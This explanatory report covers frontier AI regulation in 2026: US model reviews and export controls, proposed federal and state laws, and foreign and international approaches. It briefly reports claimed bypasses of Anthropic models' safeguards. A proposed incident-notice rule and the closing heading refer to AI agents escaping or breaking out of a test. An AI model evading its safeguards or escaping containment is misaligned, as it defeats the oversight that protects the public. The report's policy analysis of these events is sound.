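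Reynolds was wrong, though, that no one government can pass such a law. Illinois has an economy about a third the size of Britain's and isn't home to any leading developer, yet it passed its audit law with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison isn't exact, because a company would find it harder to withhold a model from one American state than from Britain. But most of the duties Byrne's committee wants resemble rules that developers already face or soon will, so copying those rules would add little to their costs and give them little reason to withhold models from Britain. A power to halt releases that was stricter than the EU's would carry more risk of that.

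The argument about foreign firms also depends on what the law would regulate. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, just as it does for imported cars. But some of the most serious risks now arise from unreleased models, and Parliament would have far more trouble regulating what an American company does with one in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, however, so British law could apply directly to at least one leading developer.

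The officials' worry about AISI is more convincing, because the institute has tested far more models than the EU's AI Office has, despite the Office's legal powers. Some of AISI's access may also depend on the US government. The Cabinet Office said AISI's latest evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

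There is some evidence that companies would keep cooperating if Britain passed a law. In late 2024, while Kyle was promising a binding law, OpenAI and Anthropic still let AISI test new models before release. Companies might react differently to an actual law, but the prospect of one evidently didn't drive them away. It may even have encouraged them to cooperate, since a company that wants to avoid compulsory testing has a reason to make voluntary testing work. By saying publicly that Britain can't risk a law, Reynolds weakened that incentive and told every developer that a threat to withhold its models might succeed.

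Close relationships with developers also create problems. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in organising the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. There is no evidence that it influenced AISI's testing, but people will find it harder to trust a private arrangement between officials and companies when the same person works for both.

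Parliament could test the access argument by giving ministers a power they may use only after a company refuses to let AISI examine a model. Companies that keep cooperating would be unaffected, so Reynolds would have to explain why any of them would leave Britain over it.

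## Why does the US government review models without a statute?

No federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model or show it to the government before release. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models within days of their launch, and two weeks later the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials relied on requests, backed by export-control powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Congress hasn't replaced this arrangement with a frontier AI law, partly because it would have to decide what happens to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

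### From repeal to review

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement did not give anyone the power to stop a release.

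Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump considered the order's reporting rule one of Biden's most "radical practices". The Trump administration then mostly left developers alone for over a year.

The government's approach changed because of models' hacking ability. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that new models could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. The few companies that had such models restricted their use, but officials expected others to catch up and be less careful.

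Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. He reportedly feared that the order would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

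The main dispute was over how long the review could take. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. The wait matters to a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every five months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, rivals' models would handle tasks about 50% longer after a 90-day wait and about 15% longer after a 30-day one.

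BGR found one other notable difference, a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. Trump signed the order on June 2. Senior aides had persuaded him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an account reposted by the University of Georgia.

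### The June order, step by step

Section 3 of the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the review of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability and a threshold on it.
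2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

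In the text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. If the partners then had exclusive access to the model for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days.

The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help a novice make a pathogen.

Trump's order rules out using section 3 to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This restriction applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

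### Anthropic and OpenAI hold back their models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws to direct Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

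The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that the US government and AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch.

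RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) cites an administration official who gave Axios an account with a different emphasis. The official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos alarmed officials. They had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release, and the letter came after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if the danger was serious enough to justify a recall, the government should have explained it to the company in writing. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge the decision in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such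 decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 was available again worldwide by the next day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, and Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant agency had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending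 against hackers.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days later than planned. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies.

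### Does the administration regularly prevent releases?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in its August blueprint for a federal law that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The criteria are unspecified, but the public cases don't show that the administration regularly prevents releases.

The government held back models from two developers, both in June. It recalled Anthropic models that were already on sale and delayed a wide release by OpenAI for less than two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before the model's July release, which is how the voluntary review is meant to work. Google is sometimes listed as a third case, but Forlini doesn't mention a recall or delay.

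Other delays may have gone unannounced, since a company that postpones a launch after a phone call from the White House has little reason to publicise it. Still, two public cases in one month are better evidence that the government is willing to intervene than that it does so regularly.

The evidence on criteria is stronger. Anthropic's letter contained no specific reasons, and OpenAI had to satisfy several agencies before the framework for reviewing models existed. Neither company could have looked up the required level of safety in advance. The administration could reasonably defend its actions in June by saying that it was dealing with new capabilities and couldn't wait for a finished rulebook.

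### A rulebook the public can't read

The administration presented its finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. It didn't publish the document, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms.

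During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which few other rules do.

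But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers would then test something close to what customers would use, though the developer's staff might already have been using the model for months.

The framework excludes open models and reportedly includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, but a voluntary American review would probably never have covered those. The exclusion matters more when an American developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

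Smaller firms disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the delay, but customers may prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Firms that were not at the preview couldn't check whether their models were covered or prepare in case they were covered later. On September 9, a coalition from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter posted by ARI (2026).

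The June order classifies the government's hacking tests, and that secrecy is justified. If the tests were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses officials worry about. But those risks don't explain why the public can't see the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework might stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which AISI depends on for its work.

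### Can a voluntary review be compulsory in practice?

The White House is right about the law. The June order contains no penalty for skipping the review, and a developer that refused would not violate the order.

In practice, refusing review looks risky. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that, according to a source, Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. At the time, Anthropic's best models were under export controls. People who usually disagree about regulation have reached much the same conclusion about the risk. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every future frontier model. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, said the administration was building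 a "de facto licensing regime".

Most companies would accept a short, planned delay to avoid what happened to Anthropic, which had to cut off paying customers without notice and had no idea when it could serve them again. The length of the delays alone doesn't explain why a company would give in. Anthropic's models were under controls for 18 days, while OpenAI's cooperation delayed it by 13. A developer that expected the same treatment and counted only lost days should refuse whenever it thought the chance of a government order was below 13/18, or about 72%.

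The pressure did have benefits. CAISI did extra testing on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security before its models returned. AISI could only have requested these steps. Companies take a request more seriously when the government has legal power it could use, but they find it hard to plan around that power when nobody has said what would trigger it.

Some of Trump's allies object to the interventions themselves. Sacks argued that America had chosen to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). His objection would apply equally to a published rule that delayed releases. ARI and OpenAI, by contrast, could accept some government review if the process were clear.

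### Self-regulation alongside the review

The September accord between Trump and six companies left this review in place and added promises about internal controls and auditing. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes these promises as sticking with self-regulation. Days after the accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

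In December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an auditor by December 31, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

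The government can examine a model's hacking ability, while the companies control most other safety work. No statute supports either arrangement, so a future president could end both without asking Congress.

### The order against state laws

Trump has also tried to limit state AI regulation without a new law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

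The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for officials to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI. The exceptions did not include frontier safety laws like California's.

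An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, only through an act of Congress or a rule an agency makes under one. The task force can argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating business across state lines, but a judge has to agree. The order didn't stop Illinois from enacting its audit law seven months later.

The threat could still discourage states that haven't legislated from doing so. A state that relies on federal money for rural broadband may decide that a frontier AI law isn't worth the risk of losing it, especially if no leading developer is based there.

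### What would a federal law change?

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to invite comments before formally introducing a bill. By early August Trahan was also co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would put oversight under civilian leadership. She argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. The June order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA, and Clayton's appointment has since increased the role of the intelligence agencies.

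Trahan revised her proposal in November. The table compares the federal routes so far. Its entries for FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI draw on Hashim, Irwin and Ford's account.

| Route | Who sets the standard? | Who tests? | Who can stop a model? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Federal agencies challenge it |
| June 2026 order and August framework | NSA director, for hacking ability only | Government, by agreement | The company; Commerce only through export controls | No change |
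| September 2026 accord | Companies | Internal team and hired auditor | The company | No change |
| SAFE AI Act | Congress, or an agency under its law | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Depends on any preemption clause Congress passes |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | Congress, or an agency under its law | Independent verifiers | Government | Depends on any preemption clause Congress passes |

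The US government has already shown that it can take a model off the market, so a power to block models would be less of an expansion of government than it may sound. The bigger change would be requiring officials to use that power under published criteria, subject to court review. No judge considered the controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, six times as long as the 72-hour halt that ARI would allow without a court.

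Government evaluators inside the companies could see how developers use unreleased models, which a review of a nearly finished product misses. But Congress would have to pay for them, and CAISI is tiny. Independent verifiers could grow faster because developers would probably pay their fees, though a verifier that wants repeat business may be reluctant to fail a customer. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but that doesn't remove the incentive to keep customers.

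### The price of preemption

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but developers everywhere would have 15 days if it were a ceiling.

Developers have good reasons to want a ceiling on state rules. They release the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would waste effort that could go into safety. So far, though, the three frontier laws are similar enough for a company to meet all of them with one framework. The case for a ceiling would be much stronger if states imposed conflicting requirements.

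A ceiling would also replace working state rules with federal ones that might not be ready. If Congress displaced state laws on the day an act passed but the federal agency needed two years to write standards, developers would face weaker rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in force until a federal equivalent took effect.

The wording would also matter for older laws. California is suing OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance statutes that apply to any kind of business. A clause that displaced every state rule "relating to" AI development might give OpenAI a new defence, while one limited to frontier safety statutes probably would not.

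### What the companies want from Congress

Three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. A federal law would protect them from surprises like those of June, and perhaps from further state laws.

OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, and third-party audits. It also includes a "procurement gate", conditions a developer must meet to sell to the government. The government can create such a gate relatively easily because it already decides what it buys, but the gate would not bind a developer that can manage without federal customers.

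The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint have to come in sequence, because the most important ones depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. An auditor, for instance, can't certify a result until someone has settled how to measure it. This criticism applies to most of the federal proposals and is a good reason to fund measurement work before the duties begin.

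Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on blocking releases. Even as it complied with the June directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". However, its October draft bill would allow blocking only for threats of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

That threshold would also have protected Anthropic in June, if its account of the demonstration is accurate. A few minor, known flaws would have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the government would probably have had to leave Fable 5 on sale. The company's principle also serves its commercial interest here. Congress could accept the principle and still choose a lower threshold, or allow a brief halt while officials investigate.

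### A new Congress in January

Control of Congress changes in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it under a new number. New committee chairs will decide which proposals get a hearing.

A law will still need support from both parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. Trump might accept a statute that displaced state laws, since he has asked for one, but many Democrats would want strong federal duties in return. A law that only added duties would probably meet resistance from Sacks and others who helped stop the May draft.

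The new majority could make the current system more open before it passes any legislation. Committees can summon officials to explain how they chose which models to hold back, and can subpoena the August framework if the White House still refuses to publish it.

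## Where have other countries and international bodies placed themselves?

Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate. They can set terms for models offered in their countries, act together, or wait for the United States and China to act. China, South Korea, Japan and Canada have each made a different choice. Of the four, only China requires official acceptance before the public can use a chatbot.

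| | Who writes the rule? | Who tests? | What penalty exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cyberspace regulator and a state standards committee | Developer, then officials | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under older laws |
| South Korea | National Assembly; the science ministry fills in details | Developer, which reports to the ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |
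| Japan | Ministries, as guidance | Developer, using the national institute's guides | None in its AI act |
| Canada | Government, in a code that companies may sign | Developer | None specific to frontier models |

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost every public chatbot. The filing works more like a licence than a notification. The developer tests its model and submits the results, officials put their own questions to the model, and the service can't launch until they accept the filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

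A state standards committee set the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard replaced its document in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model had to give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

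The EU's Code of Practice has nothing this exact. But the 31 risks are mainly about content, such as threats to the political order, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, because a novice could keep asking until the model provided them.

The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover an agent that a lab uses only internally. If a service offered to the public breaks the rules, officials apply older laws on cybersecurity and data under Article 21. If those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning, order a correction and eventually suspend the service.

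China has compulsory rules for what chatbots tell the public, but for the catastrophic risks that worry AISI, its rules are mostly voluntary and it relies much more on its companies. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to red-team their models, maintain safety teams and protect their systems, but didn't name a level of risk at which they would stop. Zhipu had gone further at Seoul. It was among the companies from several countries that, according to the UK government, agreed not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. The standards committee's governance framework has listed loss of control and weapons misuse among the risks of AI since its first version in September 2024, and the committee expanded on both a year later, but the framework is only guidance.

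### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds further conditions. Officials said at the outset that no South Korean model met them. Kaplan's figures would also put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below the threshold.

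The maximum fine is 30 million won, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about a minute. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry must first investigate and order it to comply, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order. The ministry also said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year.

The order matters more than the fine because it can require a developer to stop what it is doing wrong. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea, so that officials have someone to send the order to. The act provides a legal basis for the national AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, but leaves enforcement to the ministry. Britain is still debating whether to separate testing from regulation in this way.

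### Japan

Japan also has an AI statute, but it doesn't rely on legislation to set safety standards. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no fines and no duty to test models. It does require businesses to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance and advice. The act doesn't punish developers who ignore the advice, though privacy or copyright laws may.

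The Japanese AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and published guides to evaluation and red-teaming that September. The guides help companies that want to test well, but using them is voluntary. Japan's ministers hoped that a light-touch law would encourage businesses to adopt AI, and a country with few frontier developers loses little by waiting to see which rules work elsewhere. The weakness is that an American developer with a dangerous model could ignore the Japanese government.

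### Canada

Canada once planned to be much stricter. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act included fines of up to 5% of global revenue for some offences, and a minister boasted that Canada might be the first country to legislate. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, AI minister under Trudeau's successor Mark Carney, promised not to "over-index" on regulation, according to the Canadian news site paNOW. Solomon also said Canada wouldn't act alone if the United States and China weren't interested.

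That left a voluntary code from 2023 and a safety institute with a five-year budget of C$50 million. CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026) describes a June plan for free AI training and for laws on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices. The deputy leader of the opposition told Global News that the plan was ambitious but lacked details.

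Eight days after Canada announced the strategy, US export controls on Anthropic cut off access to the company's best models everywhere. Carney, a former central banker, said this showed the danger of depending on a few models, and compared this dependence to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. By September, he had joined other leaders in calling for compulsory testing before release. So far, Canada has changed its position mainly on international rules.

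### The network drops "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member. In December 2025 members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names that year. The new name fits the members' joint work, since they compare ways of testing and leave governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

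The network ran three joint tests in its first year:

- In November 2024 members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. Small differences in method changed the scores.
- In early 2025 they tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, on such things as privacy and help with crime. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. People also had to check the work of the AI models that graded the answers.
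- In July 2025 they moved on to agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and data leaks and Britain on hacking. They found that an agent's score can depend on settings such as the number of attempts, and that evaluators learn a lot from reading its full record.

A country with only a few testers could not easily have learned these useful lessons by itself, and English-speaking institutes would probably have missed much of the language problem. But the exercises, like the July 2026 guide to evaluation, gave advice on method and did not keep any model off the market.

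### What formal standards can do

China and the United States both vote in the ISO committee on AI, known as SC 42, so the committee can reach agreements that the network can't. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. A certificate shows that the company has a process for handling risk, but not that a particular model is safe.

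International standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them some force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Countries that never joined an AI treaty could therefore adopt a good ISO test of AI models' hacking ability into law. However, ISO usually develops standards so slowly that the test would be out of date by then.

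The G7 has tried public reporting by companies. Its Hiroshima process, led by Japan, produced a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Nobody checks the accounts, but companies all answer the same questionnaire, which makes omissions easier to spot.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

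Carney and Solomon want a stronger body. Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts in September 2026 and said it would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney's template is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

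The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It spots risks, coordinates standards and reviews whether members have put them into practice. It can't fine a bank or compel a government. In June 2026, for example, it proposed twelve practices for using AI and "strongly encouraged" the leaders of financial firms to refer to them (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

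The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can spread information quickly, which may be the best reason to copy it. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, the FSB was collecting its members' views on the risk of autonomous cyber-attacks to share among regulators and central banks (Claims Journal, 2026). By August its chair, Andrew Bailey, was telling the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). He also warned that G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, 2026).

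That second warning exposes a problem with the analogy. The FSB coordinates national supervisors who have legal powers over banks, but doesn't inspect banks itself. Most countries have no such supervisor for frontier AI, so a Technology Stability Board would have to either test models itself or persuade its members to create regulators first. Developers could refuse it the access it needs for testing, just as they can refuse AISI.

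Financial rules have also been slow. The Basel Committee, which sets capital standards for banks, finished a major package in December 2017, and Britain chose to apply it from January 2027. Solomon, however, told reporters on December 3 that Canada wanted something in place very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). An information-sharing group could start within months, while a body that examines unreleased models would take much longer.

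Canada has some support. The European groups whose open letter Uuk summarised asked the EU to back the board. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had also called for testing before release, shared incident reports and common standards. They suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. In November, the UN's secretary-general urged countries to agree on safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

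### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during 2027. It would rest on the four principles he put to MPs in November. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the summit, and the Prime Minister's Office has offered its expertise to other countries.

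*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has pitched Britain as an honest broker. Not signing the 21-country statement may have helped, since the Trump administration would be unlikely to welcome a call for compulsory testing. But Britain will be asking others to accept independent checks that it doesn't require at home. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated domestic law. If other governments take the same view, each will wait for the others to act.

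The G20's great attraction is that it includes every major AI power, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Politico's account of the British plan, relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In July 2025, China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

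The Greek headline translates as "coalition of the willing", and the plan may end up as one. The G20 set a precedent in 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the other members adopted a declaration without it. But a compact on frontier AI would be worth much less without the United States.

Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee issued a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention binds the states that ratify it, so a later government couldn't drop it as easily as a G20 declaration. The Council of Europe already has a convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 after more than two years of talks. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states choose how to apply its principles to private companies.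 A frontier safety convention would have to be stricter about companies, and the committee hopes to secure one in about half the time those talks took.

### Must shared measurement come first?

Governments can't enforce a common limit if they test models against it differently. Suppose two countries ban any model that succeeds at a certain hacking task more than half the time, and a model succeeds in 10% of attempts. One country gives it a single attempt, so it scores 10% and is allowed to launch. The other gives it ten attempts and counts a single success as enough. If the attempts are independent, it scores 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and is banned.

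This is a strong argument for settling methods before agreeing on numerical limits, but governments needn't postpone everything else. They could agree today to tell each other within 72 hours of an agent escaping, or to require developers to protect their model weights, without a common test of hacking.

An AI agreement could start with duties that outsiders can check and add capability limits later. Nuclear test bans began in a similar way. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could already detect. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban, and scientists spent the following decades working on the seismology needed to detect them.

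Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that governments promised at Seoul to agree on risk thresholds and to develop safety tests that work across borders. The institutes have since made real progress on the tests, but ministers still have to choose the thresholds, because better tests don't determine where the limits should be.

### Do national rules fail without the United States and China?

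Solomon refused early on to act alone because firms based in those two countries make most of the leading models, both open and closed. The Commons committee noted that these firms are beyond Britain's legal reach. In October, Narayan similarly said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be an isolated island.

National rules can work well for protecting people from products sold in their country, and China's filing system shows how far a government can go. But a law in Seoul or Ottawa can do little to prevent a catastrophe that starts inside a lab in California or Hangzhou.

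How much a safety law reduces the overall risk depends on which countries adopt it. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers, three American, one Chinese and one elsewhere, each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4.9%. If the fifth developer's home country passes a law that halves its risk, the total falls only to about 4.4%. An American law that halved the risk from each of the three American developers would bring it down to about 3.5%, even if China did nothing.

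So rules can be worth having even if only one of the two countries adopts them. The example leaves out competition, though, and a Chinese lab might take bigger risks if it saw a chance to overtake slower American ones. American opponents of regulation often make this argument, but they tend to overlook that Chinese developers already face a compulsory review before launch. No American statute requires such a review, although the Chinese one is mainly about content.

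Agreement between the United States and China is possible. Both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and a year later Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment required little of either country and needed no inspectors. Limiting the training or release of models would be a major sacrifice for both, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

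European officials are pursuing a global pact through the G7, G20 and UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They think the US midterm elections have improved the odds, and hope that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will work in their favour. The Democratic victory is of limited help, because Congress doesn't negotiate treaties and the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve one. Congress could do more for other countries by passing a domestic law, if it can find the votes, because that would cover labs that those countries' own laws can't reach.

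## What did each route do when AI agents broke out of a test in 2026?

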